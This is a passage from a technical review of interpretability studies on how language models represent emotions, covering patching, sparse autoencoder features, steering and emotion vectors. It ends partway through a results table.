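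They then checked whether these heads favoured words from an emotion lexicon. A ratio of 1 means that emotion words are as common among a head's most attended words as among all the content words in that turn of the dialogue. Finally, they increased each head's attention to the content words it already attended to most and had the models label emotions in a set of conversations:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3 8B |
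|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Emotion-word ratio, selected heads | 1.58 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Highest ratio in a random group of heads | 1.37 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| F1 without extra attention | 52.3 | 55.3 | 60.3 |
| F1 with extra attention, selected heads | 59.9 | 58.0 | 63.2 |
| F1 with extra attention, random heads in the same layers | 45.6 | 55.3 | 56.2 |

This is some of the best evidence for the gathering step, because the intervention only changes how strongly certain heads draw on words already in the conversation. It copies nothing from another run, so it cannot bring in an answer word. Labelling improved in all three models, whereas the same change to other heads in the same layers did not help or made it worse.

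The spread over early, middle and late layers is harder to reconcile with a narrow band in the middle. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since Tang and colleagues credit a head for a partial shift, while Tak and colleagues count only changed labels. An early head that closes a tenth of the gap would therefore count in the first study but not in the second. The models are also larger, and information from a single cue word may take a different route than information from a whole situation.

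### Whether the feed-forward sublayers process the result

For the knife sentence, the proposed mechanism is that attention in layers 9 to 11 brings information about the knife, the housemate and the attack to the colon, where the feed-forward sublayers turn it into a state that favours "fear".

The evidence for the second step is weak. Feed-forward patches peak slightly later than attention patches, but this would happen even if the feed-forward sublayers only amplified the source's information without interpreting it, because their output reflects that information once attention has delivered it. The knockouts show that the model needs the feed-forward outputs of layers 9 to 11, but they don't show what those outputs contribute.

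A combined patch could test this step. Researchers would copy the source run's attention outputs in layers 9 to 11 into the target run, while holding each feed-forward output at the colon from layer 9 upwards at its value in the unpatched target run. If the answer still became "fear", the transfer would not require the feed-forward sublayers to process the new information. If the transfer worked when those outputs were free to change but failed when they were held fixed, that processing would be necessary.

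The gathering step also needs a more direct test, because a patched attention output mixes information from all the tokens in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a way to isolate the part that comes from a chosen group of tokens G:

c(G) = Σₕ Σₛ αₕₛ · Wₕvₕₛ

The sums run over the heads h of one layer and the tokens s in the group. The weight αₕₛ is the attention that head h gives to token s, vₕₛ is the value vector, and Wₕ converts that vector into a contribution to the hidden state. Researchers can swap only the group's contribution between two runs. In the emotion task, one group could be the words of the description and another the labels of the solved examples. If the proposed mechanism is right, swapping the description's contribution should account for most of the transfer. A successful swap could still reflect differences in attention weights,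 value vectors or both.

### An emotion or an answer word

The patches of Tak and colleagues are ambiguous in the same way as probes at the last token, because the source's emotion and its answer are the same word. The patch would change the answer whether the attention output of layer 10 represents the tenant's fear or simply raises the score of the word "fear".

Some patched runs ended on a label close in meaning to the source's, which is weak evidence that the patch carried emotional content such as threat or unpleasantness. But words with similar meanings may also have similar output vectors, so a patch that only promoted the word "fear" could raise their scores too.

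Evidence from another task suggests that models can process a concept separately from choosing the word for it. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads around layers 33 to 42 probably support inference over concepts, while heads in layers 79 and 80 may turn the result into a word. In Llama 3.2 1B, late attention had little effect on emotion labels. If that model also selects the emotion word late, the feed-forward sublayers or the final scoring step would have to do it.

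An experiment with coded answers could separate the two readings. Each prompt would tell the model to answer with a letter, and the code would differ between source and target:

| | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source: knife | A | B | C |
| Target: cake | B | C | A |

Without a patch, the model should answer A for the knife and C for the cake. Researchers would copy the attention outputs of the middle layers from the knife run into the cake run. If these outputs carry fear, the answer in the cake run should change to B, the letter that stands for fear in that run. If they carry the letter chosen in the knife run, the answer should change to A. If the patch has no effect, the answer stays C.

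Repeating the patch at different depths could also show where the model converts the emotion into an answer, since the output should switch from B to A at that point. The codes would add a lookup step that the original task doesn't have, and a model with 1 billion parameters may not follow them reliably. The experiment would probably need a larger model, and so a wider window.

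## How features change from syntax to situation to emotion

Probes and patches treat a hidden state as one block, so they can't easily separate a representation of the knife attack from a representation of the fear it caused. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, split hidden states into smaller parts and examine what each part responds to. They first published the work in April 2026 as *From Syntax to Emotion*, where they argued that features appear in three phases, with syntax first, then concepts such as objects and situations, and emotions only in later layers. In June they revised the paper, adding four models and turning to why some emotions are harder to recognise than others. The revised abstract and conclusion no longer mention the three phases.

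### Splitting a hidden state into features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of h, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active on any input.

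In Gemma-2-9B, h has 3,584 numbers, while the autoencoders in this study have about 16,000 or 32,000 features per layer. The knife sentence might activate one feature for weapons, another for shared homes and a third for fear. Setting feature i to zero subtracts zᵢ times its direction from the reconstruction and leaves the other features unchanged, so it is much more selective than zeroing a whole attention output.

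### The three phases

Shu and colleagues collected 9,870 texts whose writers had labelled them with anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5 per cent of features for each emotion. They sorted these features into syntax, concept and emotion groups, using short machine-written descriptions of each feature. They then plotted each group against depth and scaled each curve to its own maximum. They defined a group as emerging at the layer where its curve reaches 5 per cent of that maximum and stays at or above that level for five layers.

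The groups emerged in the order syntax, concept, emotion. A plot for each model shows the boundaries between phases, but the paper does not state them as layer numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the listed emotion-phase features start at layer 16.

Scaling each curve to its own maximum affects where a group seems to emerge. Suppose the concept curve peaks at 40 units and the emotion curve at 200, and both are at 4 units in layer 8. The concept group is then at 10 per cent of its maximum and counts as having emerged, while the emotion group is at only 2 per cent and does not. If activations generally grow with depth, that would have the same effect on any group that peaks late. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found such growth in the feed-forward outputs of 11 models, none of them from the Gemma or Llama families. Using a common scale may well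 leave the order of the phases unchanged, but it may shift their exact boundaries.

The descriptions are a bigger worry. Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, looked for emotion features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In Llama, they picked some features by how strongly texts about an emotion activated them, and later checked which words those features promote. The top feature for boredom texts promoted "wait", "waiting" and "patience", and the one for excitement promoted "festival", "concert" and "camping". Someone describing the boredom feature from its activating texts might write "boredom" and put it in the emotion group, while someone looking at the promoted words would write "waiting" and put it in the concept group.

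Presa and de Oliveira also found features that promote emotion words at about half depth, in layer 15 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma. For 24 of 27 emotions, adding a single feature at that layer of Llama produced text that a panel of language models matched to the intended emotion. Their autoencoders had 131,072 features, several times as many as those of Shu and colleagues, who acknowledge that wider autoencoders might separate finer concepts. A small autoencoder could merge a weak mid-depth feature for boredom with its neighbours, making emotion seem to appear in later layers than it does. But Presa and de Oliveira added these features to generate emotional writing, so their result doesn't show that the models use them at that depth to infer an emotion.

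### Tracing the answer back through the phases

A feature that is active on frightening texts may have no influence on the answer. To find the ones that do, Shu and colleagues used a procedure they call phase-stratified causal tracing, which starts at the end of the network:

1. Zero a feature from the emotion phase, run the remaining layers, and record how far the output score of the emotion falls.
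2. Keep the features whose removal makes a clear difference.
3. Go back to earlier features, zero them, and record how far the late features from step 2 weaken.

For the knife sentence, the procedure might first find a late feature whose removal lowers the score for "fear". It could then find an earlier feature for physical attacks that activates the late one.

This left 105 causal features in Gemma-2-2B, 256 in Gemma-2-9B and 92 in Llama 3.1 8B. The revised paper gives higher counts of 121, 264 and 138. Either count for Gemma-2-2B is a tiny fraction of the more than 400,000 features in the autoencoders for all 26 of its layers.

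In the revision, the researchers also tested whether selected features in one layer act through those in the next selected layer. They removed the earlier set, which lowered the emotion's score, and then restored the later set to its normal values:

R = (score with the later set restored − score after removal) / (normal score − score after removal)

R is 0 if restoring the later features recovers none of the lost output score and 1 if it recovers all of it. For fear in Gemma-2-2B, removal lowered the output score by 1.28 points and restoration recovered 1.10 of them. Across seven models, R averaged 0.91 for fear and 0.65 for disgust.

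Shu and colleagues take this as evidence of a sequential pathway. It is evidence that the earlier features act through the later ones, but the later ones may not compute anything new. Because the residual stream carries directions forward, the autoencoders of two layers can both pick up the same fear direction. Removing it in layer 20 would then also remove it in layer 22, and putting it back in layer 22 would restore the score. R would therefore be high whether the model computed "fear" from "attack" or only copied "fear" forward.

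### Why disgust and surprise are hard

Without examples in the prompt, the seven models recognised fear, joy and sadness fairly well, with average F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.82. They reached only 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise. The causal features suggest a different reason for each. In this table, "effect" is the average influence of one feature on the output score of its emotion:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
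|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust: features | 38 | 86 | 30 |
| Disgust: effect | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Disgust: F1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Fear: features | 10 | 26 | 15 |
| Fear: effect | 1.35 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| Fear: F1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Surprise: features | 18 | 35 | 21 |
| Surprise: effect | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.43 |
| Surprise: F1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Disgust depends on many weak features, at least in the two Gemma models. In Llama, its features are the weakest, but sadness has more features (37). Many disgust features are active together with anger features, which tend to have more influence on the answer. Patching disgust features into other texts often changed the answer to "anger" instead of "disgust".

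Some of this overlap may come from the labels. A person who reports disgust at somebody's cruelty is probably angry too, but each text can have only one label. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the models consistently favour anger over disgust, which ambiguous labels alone would not obviously explain.

The same explanation doesn't work for surprise. Like fear, surprise has few features and they are strong, yet the models recognise it worst of all the emotions. This is because its features are also weakly active on texts about other emotions, especially joy.

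How compact an emotion looks also depends on the autoencoder. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, one of the added models, the researchers used two autoencoders with different sparsity settings on the same network. One gave 20 causal features for fear with an average effect of 2.07, and the other gave 103 with an average effect of 0.20. A feature count from a single autoencoder is therefore weak evidence, but the contrast between fear and disgust holds in most of the settings, so it probably reflects the models.

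### Making weak features stronger

If the model detects disgust poorly because its disgust features are too weak, strengthening them should help. Shu and colleagues multiplied the activations of all disgust features in one late layer by up to 16. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, a factor of 8 raised the F1 for disgust from 0.29 to 0.62, and the average for the other emotions rose slightly. Amplifying the surprise features in layer 20 the same way lowered the F1 for surprise from 0.30 to 0.13 and for the other emotions from 0.56 to 0.22.

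Suppose a text about an unexpected gift adds 3 points to the "joy" score and 0.5 to the "surprise" score. Multiplying the surprise features by 8 raises the 0.5 to 4, so "surprise" outscores "joy" even though the writer reported joy. Disgust features are presumably so weakly active on most other texts that multiplying them does little harm.

The researchers then learned a separate multiplier for every causal feature, about 251 per model, from 400 training texts for each emotion. The model's own weights stayed fixed. Perplexity, in the last row, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

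| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1, no examples | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Average F1, examples in the prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Average F1, steered | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Disgust F1, before and after steering | 0.24 → 0.68 | 0.44 → 0.70 | 0.49 → 0.66 |
| Surprise F1, before and after steering | 0.29 → 0.45 | 0.32 → 0.58 | 0.29 → 0.44 |
| Perplexity, before and after steering | 17.54 → 17.62 | 13.27 → 13.39 | 11.51 → 11.53 |

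Steering raised average F1 across all seven models from 0.60 to 0.70. On two other emotion datasets, the gains were about half as large, from 0.41 to 0.46 and from 0.43 to 0.49. Telltale words don't explain the improvement. When the researchers removed texts with words or word pairs that gave away the label, and balanced the remaining 1,332 across emotions, steering still raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.65.

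Steering had a negligible effect on general ability in the tests, with scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading averaging 0.74 with and without it. This is partly because the method multiplies a feature's activation, which leaves an inactive feature at zero, and encyclopedia articles or science questions seldom activate a disgust feature. Steering did have side effects on the emotion task itself. With three other wordings of the emotion prompt, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B's score fell from 0.64 to 0.61 after steering, and the F1 for joy in Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

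The gains are real, but they may come more from correcting a bias in the model's answers than from recognizing emotions better. A model that can tell disgust from anger but rarely answers "disgust" would also improve if its score for that word were raised. A useful baseline would be to add one learned constant to each of the six label scores, which would correct the bias without using any features. If this recovered most of the gain, the 251 multipliers would be weak evidence of how the model represents disgust.

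### Situations, emotions or output words

Shu and colleagues use the phases to dispute the claim that the middle layers represent emotion. They argue that probes succeed there by detecting situations that correlate with emotions.

The patching results of Tak and colleagues at layers 9 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B don't refute this. If a patch carries information about the attack to the final colon, the later layers can still derive "fear" from it, and the answer changes just as it would if the patch had carried the fear itself. The two accounts also roughly agree on location, since layer 10 of 16 in Llama and layer 16 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B are both at about 62 per cent of depth. Depths in different models are only loosely comparable, but the accounts differ mostly on what the hidden state contains at that point.

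The late features are open to a similar objection, because they may be preparing the output word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of the same two Gemma-2 models, also using autoencoders with about 16,000 features. They compared the words each feature's direction points towards with the words that activate it and the words it makes more likely when amplified. The words a feature pointed towards mostly matched those that activated it in the first half of the network and those it made more likely in the last third. For example, a feature in layer 22 made the model write about hair, but "hair" was not among the words that activated it most.

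On this evidence, we would expect late features for "fear" in any task whose answer is "fear". Lad and colleagues describe a similar change for text in general, in which models start converting meaning into next-word predictions about halfway through their layers. The tracing procedure also favours such features because its first step is to keep those whose removal lowers the label's score.

But a feature can both promote a word and represent an emotion. Arad and colleagues count only literal matches between words, so a feature that responded to knives, cliffs and growling dogs and promoted "fear" would have no match on the input side, even though it linked very different situations to the right emotion.

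Some of the causal features seem to carry more than the answer word. When Shu and colleagues grouped the disgust features of Gemma-2-2B by the texts that activate them, one cluster responded to physical contamination, such as a spoiled pistachio or a person eating live worms. The other responded mainly to offensive conduct, such as a fellow soldier's cruelty. We would not expect a feature that only prepared the word "disgust" to distinguish the two. The joy features divide less cleanly into shared experiences and achievements, since the shared-experience cluster also includes winning a race and winning a video game. These features lie between the concept group and the emotion group because they favour one emotion label, but only for certain kinds of event.

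## How context changes the emotion represented at each word

The experiments described so far mostly gave a model a short text and asked which emotion it contained. In ordinary conversation, nobody asks for a label, and the emotion can change from one sentence to the next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) followed emotions word by word through such text in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found that early layers mostly reflected the emotion of the word itself, while later layers reflected the emotion of its context.

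### How the emotion vectors are made

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write short stories about 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, or 205,200 in total. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to show the fear through details such as shaking hands. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged each story's hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.

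At a given layer, the vector for emotion e is

v(e) = m(e) − m

Here m(e) is the average over the stories about e, and m is the average over all emotions. The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model. They found the main directions u₁, u₂, … along which those activations varied, enough to cover half of the variance, and removed them from each vector:

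v(e) ← v(e) − Σₖ (v(e)·uₖ) uₖ

Projecting the hidden state at a word onto v(e) measures the emotion e at that word. A high value for "terrified" at a comma means the hidden state there resembles the model's hidden states when it processes stories about terror.

The vectors can't come from the emotion words themselves, but they may still depend heavily on vocabulary. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model without assistant training. It also built vectors from the token embeddings alone, before any layer had run. The main axis of these vectors correlated at 0.48 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.72 at layer 31 of 46. Word choice alone therefore explains part of the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. For arousal, which separates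 agitated emotions from calm ones, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so that distinction depends much more on the layers.

### The same words after different beginnings

In one pair of prompts, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately. Both prompts then say that the couple is throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow and ask what to do. In the early layers, activation on the "happy" vector differs most at "hard" and "good" and barely differs during the party sentence. In the late layers, a difference remains during that sentence, peaking at "throwing" and continuing at a low level, and it is pronounced at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Only one word differs between the prompts, so any later difference must come from that word, either directly or through the words in between.

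The next two prompts differ only in the dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, that the user has just taken: 1,000 mg in one and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. In both, the user feels "really great", reports that the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. Early layers show no clear difference at the digit. In late layers, the "terrified" vector becomes more active for the higher dose, most of all at the colon after "Assistant".

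The digit is a poor place to test the early layers because Tylenol is only mentioned later, so no layer has the information needed to represent the dose as dangerous. The later words are more informative. The "terrified" vector is active there even though the user is cheerful, so it can't simply represent the speaker's mood. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) confirmed in Llama 3.1 8B that changing a number in a prompt can change emotion vector activations.

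To study negation, Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages in which users said they were feeling an emotion with messages in which they said they were not. At the emotion word, the early layers respond similarly to both. By the late layers, activation drops to near zero when the emotion is negated but remains strongly positive when it is not. At the colon after "Assistant", the difference also appears only in later layers.

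At "now", the last word of the user's statement, even early layers distinguish the two versions. This complicates the idea that early layers represent words regardless of context. Attention in a layer can only use the output of lower layers at earlier positions, so the early layers at "now" can't have copied the result from the late layers at the emotion word. They must have detected the negation in some other way, perhaps by attending to "not" directly.

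The last experiment uses 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions and a later statement mentions both people again. When "her" refers to a calm friend, for example, the "calm" vector is barely active at that word in early layers but becomes active in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stays low. If the model kept only a general impression of the emotions in the text, both vectors should rise. The researchers conclude that the model links each emotion to a person and retrieves it when the text mentions that person again. Their measurements don't show whether attention goes from "her" directly to "calm" or to a word in between where the model has stored the link.

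### Sentiment stored at punctuation

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) had already found this kind of intermediate storage for sentiment, the simpler contrast between positive and negative. In the small GPT-2 and Pythia models it studied, a single direction captured most of the contrast.

Negation also changed the value along this direction. In 27 examples with phrases such as "Don't doubt it", the value at the negated word changed sign between the outputs of layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how the direction was calculated. In Claude, the value for a negated emotion falls to near zero instead. That makes sense, because sentiment runs from positive to negative, whereas somebody who isn't afraid could be feeling almost anything.

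To find where sentiment is stored, researchers gave Pythia 2.8B stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to complete "John feels very" with a word such as "excited" or "nervous". The researchers patched in information from a version with the preferences reversed, holding the attention weights fixed so that the model could not shift attention away from the patched tokens. Patching the phrases about preferences, such as "John hates parties", along with their commas reduced the difference between the two answers' logits by 75 per cent. Patching only the words before the commas reduced it by 38 per cent and patching only the commas by 37 per cent, so the commas mattered about as much as the words.

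Punctuation mattered more when the preference was further from the question. Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop and added irrelevant text about hats between it and the question. Without the added text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases, and with 22 added tokens it had 1.15 times.

The pattern also held for real film reviews. The researchers selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent, nearly half as large a drop, although the researchers had made no effort to ensure that the commas ended emotional phrases.

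Information about emotion may move between words in the same way, with the model storing the couple's difficulties at a full stop before they affect the emotion represented at the words about the party. Patching only the last few tokens of a prompt would miss this intermediate step. But an emotion vector's activity at punctuation doesn't prove that the model stores emotion there. In a large collection of documents, Hollowell found that 52.6 per cent of the 171 emotion vectors had their highest activation on a numeral, punctuation mark, space or function word, compared with 66 per cent of random directions. In the 148 cases where one of a vector's top documents contained the word for its emotion, activation peaked on that word only 9 times.

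A reading at one token is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The marriage and Tylenol experiments are less affected because they compare the same token in two nearly identical prompts, which cancels out much of the vector's response to the token itself.

### From the meaning of the prompt to the tone of the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues propose that the representation changes gradually with depth. Early layers encode the emotional tone of individual words, the next layers combine that tone with the context, and later layers represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce.

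Eight prompts were written so that the user's emotion should differ from that of the reply. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the model replies that it is concerned. The emotion readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with those at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11). The "loving" vector was more active at the colon than at the full stop in all eight cases.

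The researchers then had the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion readings over those tokens. This average correlated more strongly with the readings at the colon (0.87, or 76 per cent of variance shared) than with those at the user's full stop (0.59, or 35 per cent).

Some of the colon's advantage may come from features that most replies share. If the assistant is nearly always warm, "loving" will be high both at the colon and in the reply, whatever the user wrote. Comparing each colon with the replies to the other seven prompts would show how much of the 0.87 is specific to the reply that follows.

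Comparing Claude before and after assistant training provides further evidence that late layers at the colon reflect the planned reply. Using the same vectors for both models, the researchers found that the activations at the colon differed more in later layers. We would expect this if those layers represent the tone of the reply, since the training changes how the model replies.

The Tylenol result is harder to interpret because a warning about an overdose involves both an alarmed tone and an assessment that the user is in danger. High "terrified" activation at the colon could reflect either. Asking the model to reply with only the number of words in the message would help to separate them. The activation should fall if the late layers represent only the emotion of the coming text, but could stay high if they also represent an assessment of the danger.

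Nearly all of this evidence comes from reading activations, which shows where an emotion is detectable but not whether the model uses it there. One steering experiment suggests that an emotion can be detectable in layers where the model makes little use of it. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and added the "blissful" or "hostile" vector at the words describing some of them. Without steering, the two vectors' activations predicted Claude's preferences about equally well across layers, but adding the vectors strongly affected those preferences only in the middle layers.

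The depth pattern also comes from a single closed model, and the researchers give no layer numbers. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that the similarities between emotion vectors changed most rapidly around the middle of the network, at layers 22 to 26 of 46. In earlier layers, the similarities stayed close to those in the token embeddings, which is consistent with early layers reflecting mainly the words themselves. Other models may differ, as van der Ben and colleagues found for valence.

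### The present speaker and the other speaker

In a conversation, the model has to distinguish the user's emotion from the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly assigned emotion, such as an excited user and a melancholy assistant. They calculated separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during the user's turns and during the assistant's turns.

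The vector for the human's anger while the human speaks was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger while the assistant speaks. The vectors for the listener's anger were also similar to each other, but nearly orthogonal to those for the speaker's anger. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names. The model seems to distinguish the speaker from the listener, rather than having a special representation for the assistant. The vectors from the stories were closer to the speaker's vectors than to the listener's.

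The other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to the other person's emotion. When the researchers added the present-speaker vector for "afraid" after a neutral greeting, the model pleaded for help. When they added the other-speaker vector instead, it reassured the user with "You're safe." The present-speaker vectors closest to the other-speaker vector for anger were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36. Single replies are weak evidence of what a vector represents, because some steered replies made little sense. For example, the other-speaker vector for "surprised" produced a welcome to a luxury car dealership.

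### The search for a persistent emotional state

The emotion vectors in Claude mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the words that come next. They don't persist as a person's mood does. Someone who has had bad news, for example, is usually still sad while reading a cheerful advertisement.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that would reveal a speaker's emotion at every word, even when the speaker was talking about something else. They generated texts with a preamble describing how a speaker felt, then trained a linear probe to identify that emotion from the speaker's own words. The probe had 15 emotions to choose from, so chance was 6.7 per cent. Its accuracy on unseen examples was:

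| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses somebody else's emotion | 82.6% |

The probe failed on ordinary documents despite these promising results. Its activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the training texts.

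The way the texts were made may explain this. Most of the preambles were written from instructions to state the speaker's emotion explicitly, and attention could carry that information to later words. In four of the five conditions, a model that knew the emotion also wrote the speaker's words and may have left clues to the emotion in them. Only the neutral-topic condition used existing dialogues, and its accuracy was about half that of the others.

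Another candidate for a lasting inner state came from the dialogues in which a speaker hid an emotion. The researchers calculated vectors for the hidden emotions, but these were active mainly when somebody denied or deflected an emotion, for example by saying "I am not angry". When they added the vector for hidden fear to a story about a man whose creditor had threatened to kill him, the man said he wasn't afraid of anything. The vector seems to represent the denial of fear more than fear itself.

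A persistent state may still exist in a form that a linear probe can't read. Or the model may keep the information in the key and value vectors that attention computes for earlier tokens, and retrieve it when needed, as it appears to do at "her". An assistant could then stay sympathetic throughout a long reply by looking up the user's bad news again at each word.

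## Whether models respond to situations or to emotion words

A probe that finds sadness in "I was devastated by the loss" may have detected only the word "devastated". Patching can't rule this out, because a patch from that text could carry either the meaning of that word or an inference about the loss. Michael Keeman, a clinical psychologist, tested this objection in *Whether, Not Which* with texts that convey emotion only through events and behaviour. In one, a woman's kitchen table is set for two, with a man's photo and a small urn across from her seat. Most readers would recognise grief, although no word in the text names it.

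### How often the usual texts name the emotion

Keeman's claim that every earlier study used texts with explicit emotion words is too strong for crowd-enVENT, the corpus that Tak and colleagues used. Troiano and colleagues expected fewer such words in it than in free text, because the sentence that the writers had to complete already named the emotion. They told some of the writers to avoid common topics, but didn't tell them to avoid emotion words.

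Many writers named the emotion anyway. The paper lists 15 texts whose emotion all five readers identified correctly. In nine of them, dots mark where the researchers hid an emotion word from the readers. The other six, including the ones about the knife attack and the strawberry cobbler, needed no masking. These 15 are not a random sample, but they show that the corpus includes both texts that name the emotion and texts that don't.

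The objection therefore applies to part of the evidence from this corpus. That part may be large, because Tak and colleagues kept only the texts that the model labelled correctly, and a text that names its emotion is easy to label. They could check this by splitting the corpus into texts with and without emotion words and repeating the patches on each group.

In *AIPsy-Affect*, a follow-up that introduces a larger set of texts, Keeman (2026) extends the complaint to the stories used to derive Claude's emotion vectors, even though Claude had to write them without the emotion word. SEV, a dataset for studying how models write emotionally, also excludes emotion words.

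### Telling emotional texts from neutral ones

For the first study, Keeman wrote 96 vignettes, 12 for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, so grief follows a death, the ruin of a career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts cover the same topics without the emotion. In one pair, printed in the follow-up, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four per cent and the father adds the figures to a spreadsheet.

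The comparison set has 80 crowd-enVENT texts with explicit emotion words, ten per emotion. Keeman ran all the texts through Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without instruction tuning. He used the prompt format of Tak and colleagues and trained linear probes at the final colon.

He reports the probes' performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For two classes, this is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen emotional text higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. With three emotional and three neutral texts there are nine pairs, so a probe that ranks eight of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.89.

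On the vignettes without emotion words, the probes separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly in all six models, with AUROCs of 0.999 or 1.000. They reached that level between 9 and 38 per cent of the way through the network. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B also scored 1.000 without the two solved examples in the prompt, which contain emotion words, so those examples were not responsible for the result.

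This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. A probe that needed words like "devastated" would have failed on these vignettes.

### What else separates the two sets

The emotional vignettes might be more vivid than the neutral texts, so the probe could be detecting vividness instead of emotion. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed descriptions of things such as watchmaking, tidal flats and canal locks, about as long as the vignettes (105 words on average, against 116). He applied the trained probe to them at layer 10 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, the only model in this test. The probe gave the descriptions an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, and the highest score was 0.34, for a salt flat. The vignettes averaged 0.999, but this overstates the probe's performance because it was trained on them.

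Vividness is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least in this model. However, the descriptions also lack conflict, danger, urgency and anything at stake for a person, and the probe could be detecting any of these. It could also be detecting a departure from routine, because Keeman made the neutral versions by replacing losses and betrayals with routine events. Texts about people in which something unexpected but unimportant happens, such as a librarian finding a book on the wrong shelf, would be a useful addition.

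Single words may also still help a model identify an emotion when the text doesn't name it. In the follow-up, Keeman applied VADER, a program that scores sentiment by looking up words in a list, to 192 vignettes and their neutral counterparts. The test statistic he reports implies that VADER's scores separate the two sets with an AUROC of about 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The strongly positive or negative words it found include "death", "died" and "wrong", though none of them names an emotion. A text without the word "grief" can also still contain "urn", which a model can associate with grief without working out who has died.

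VADER uses a fixed word list, so other word-count methods could probably beat its score of 0.69. A stronger test would be to train a word-frequency classifier on these texts, as Bollepally and colleagues did on theirs. If that classifier also scored close to 1.000, the probes' success would be weak evidence that the models understand the situations.

For this kind of probe, 192 texts is a small set. A hidden state in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 coordinates, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any division of the texts. Keeman guarded against memorisation by testing each probe on the fifth of the texts held out from its training. But one person wrote all the texts, and this test does not rule out differences that run through the whole set. If he tends to write about routine in longer sentences or with more numbers, the probe can learn that habit and succeed on the held-out texts too.

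No independent readers labelled the vignettes either, so each label is the emotion its author intended. This matters little for telling an emptied college fund from a growing one, but more for telling rage from loathing.

### Naming the emotion is harder

The probes did slightly worse at telling the eight emotions apart when the texts contained no emotion words. In this table, the last two columns show what happened when Keeman trained a probe on one set of texts and tested it on the other:

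| Model | With emotion words | Without emotion words | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
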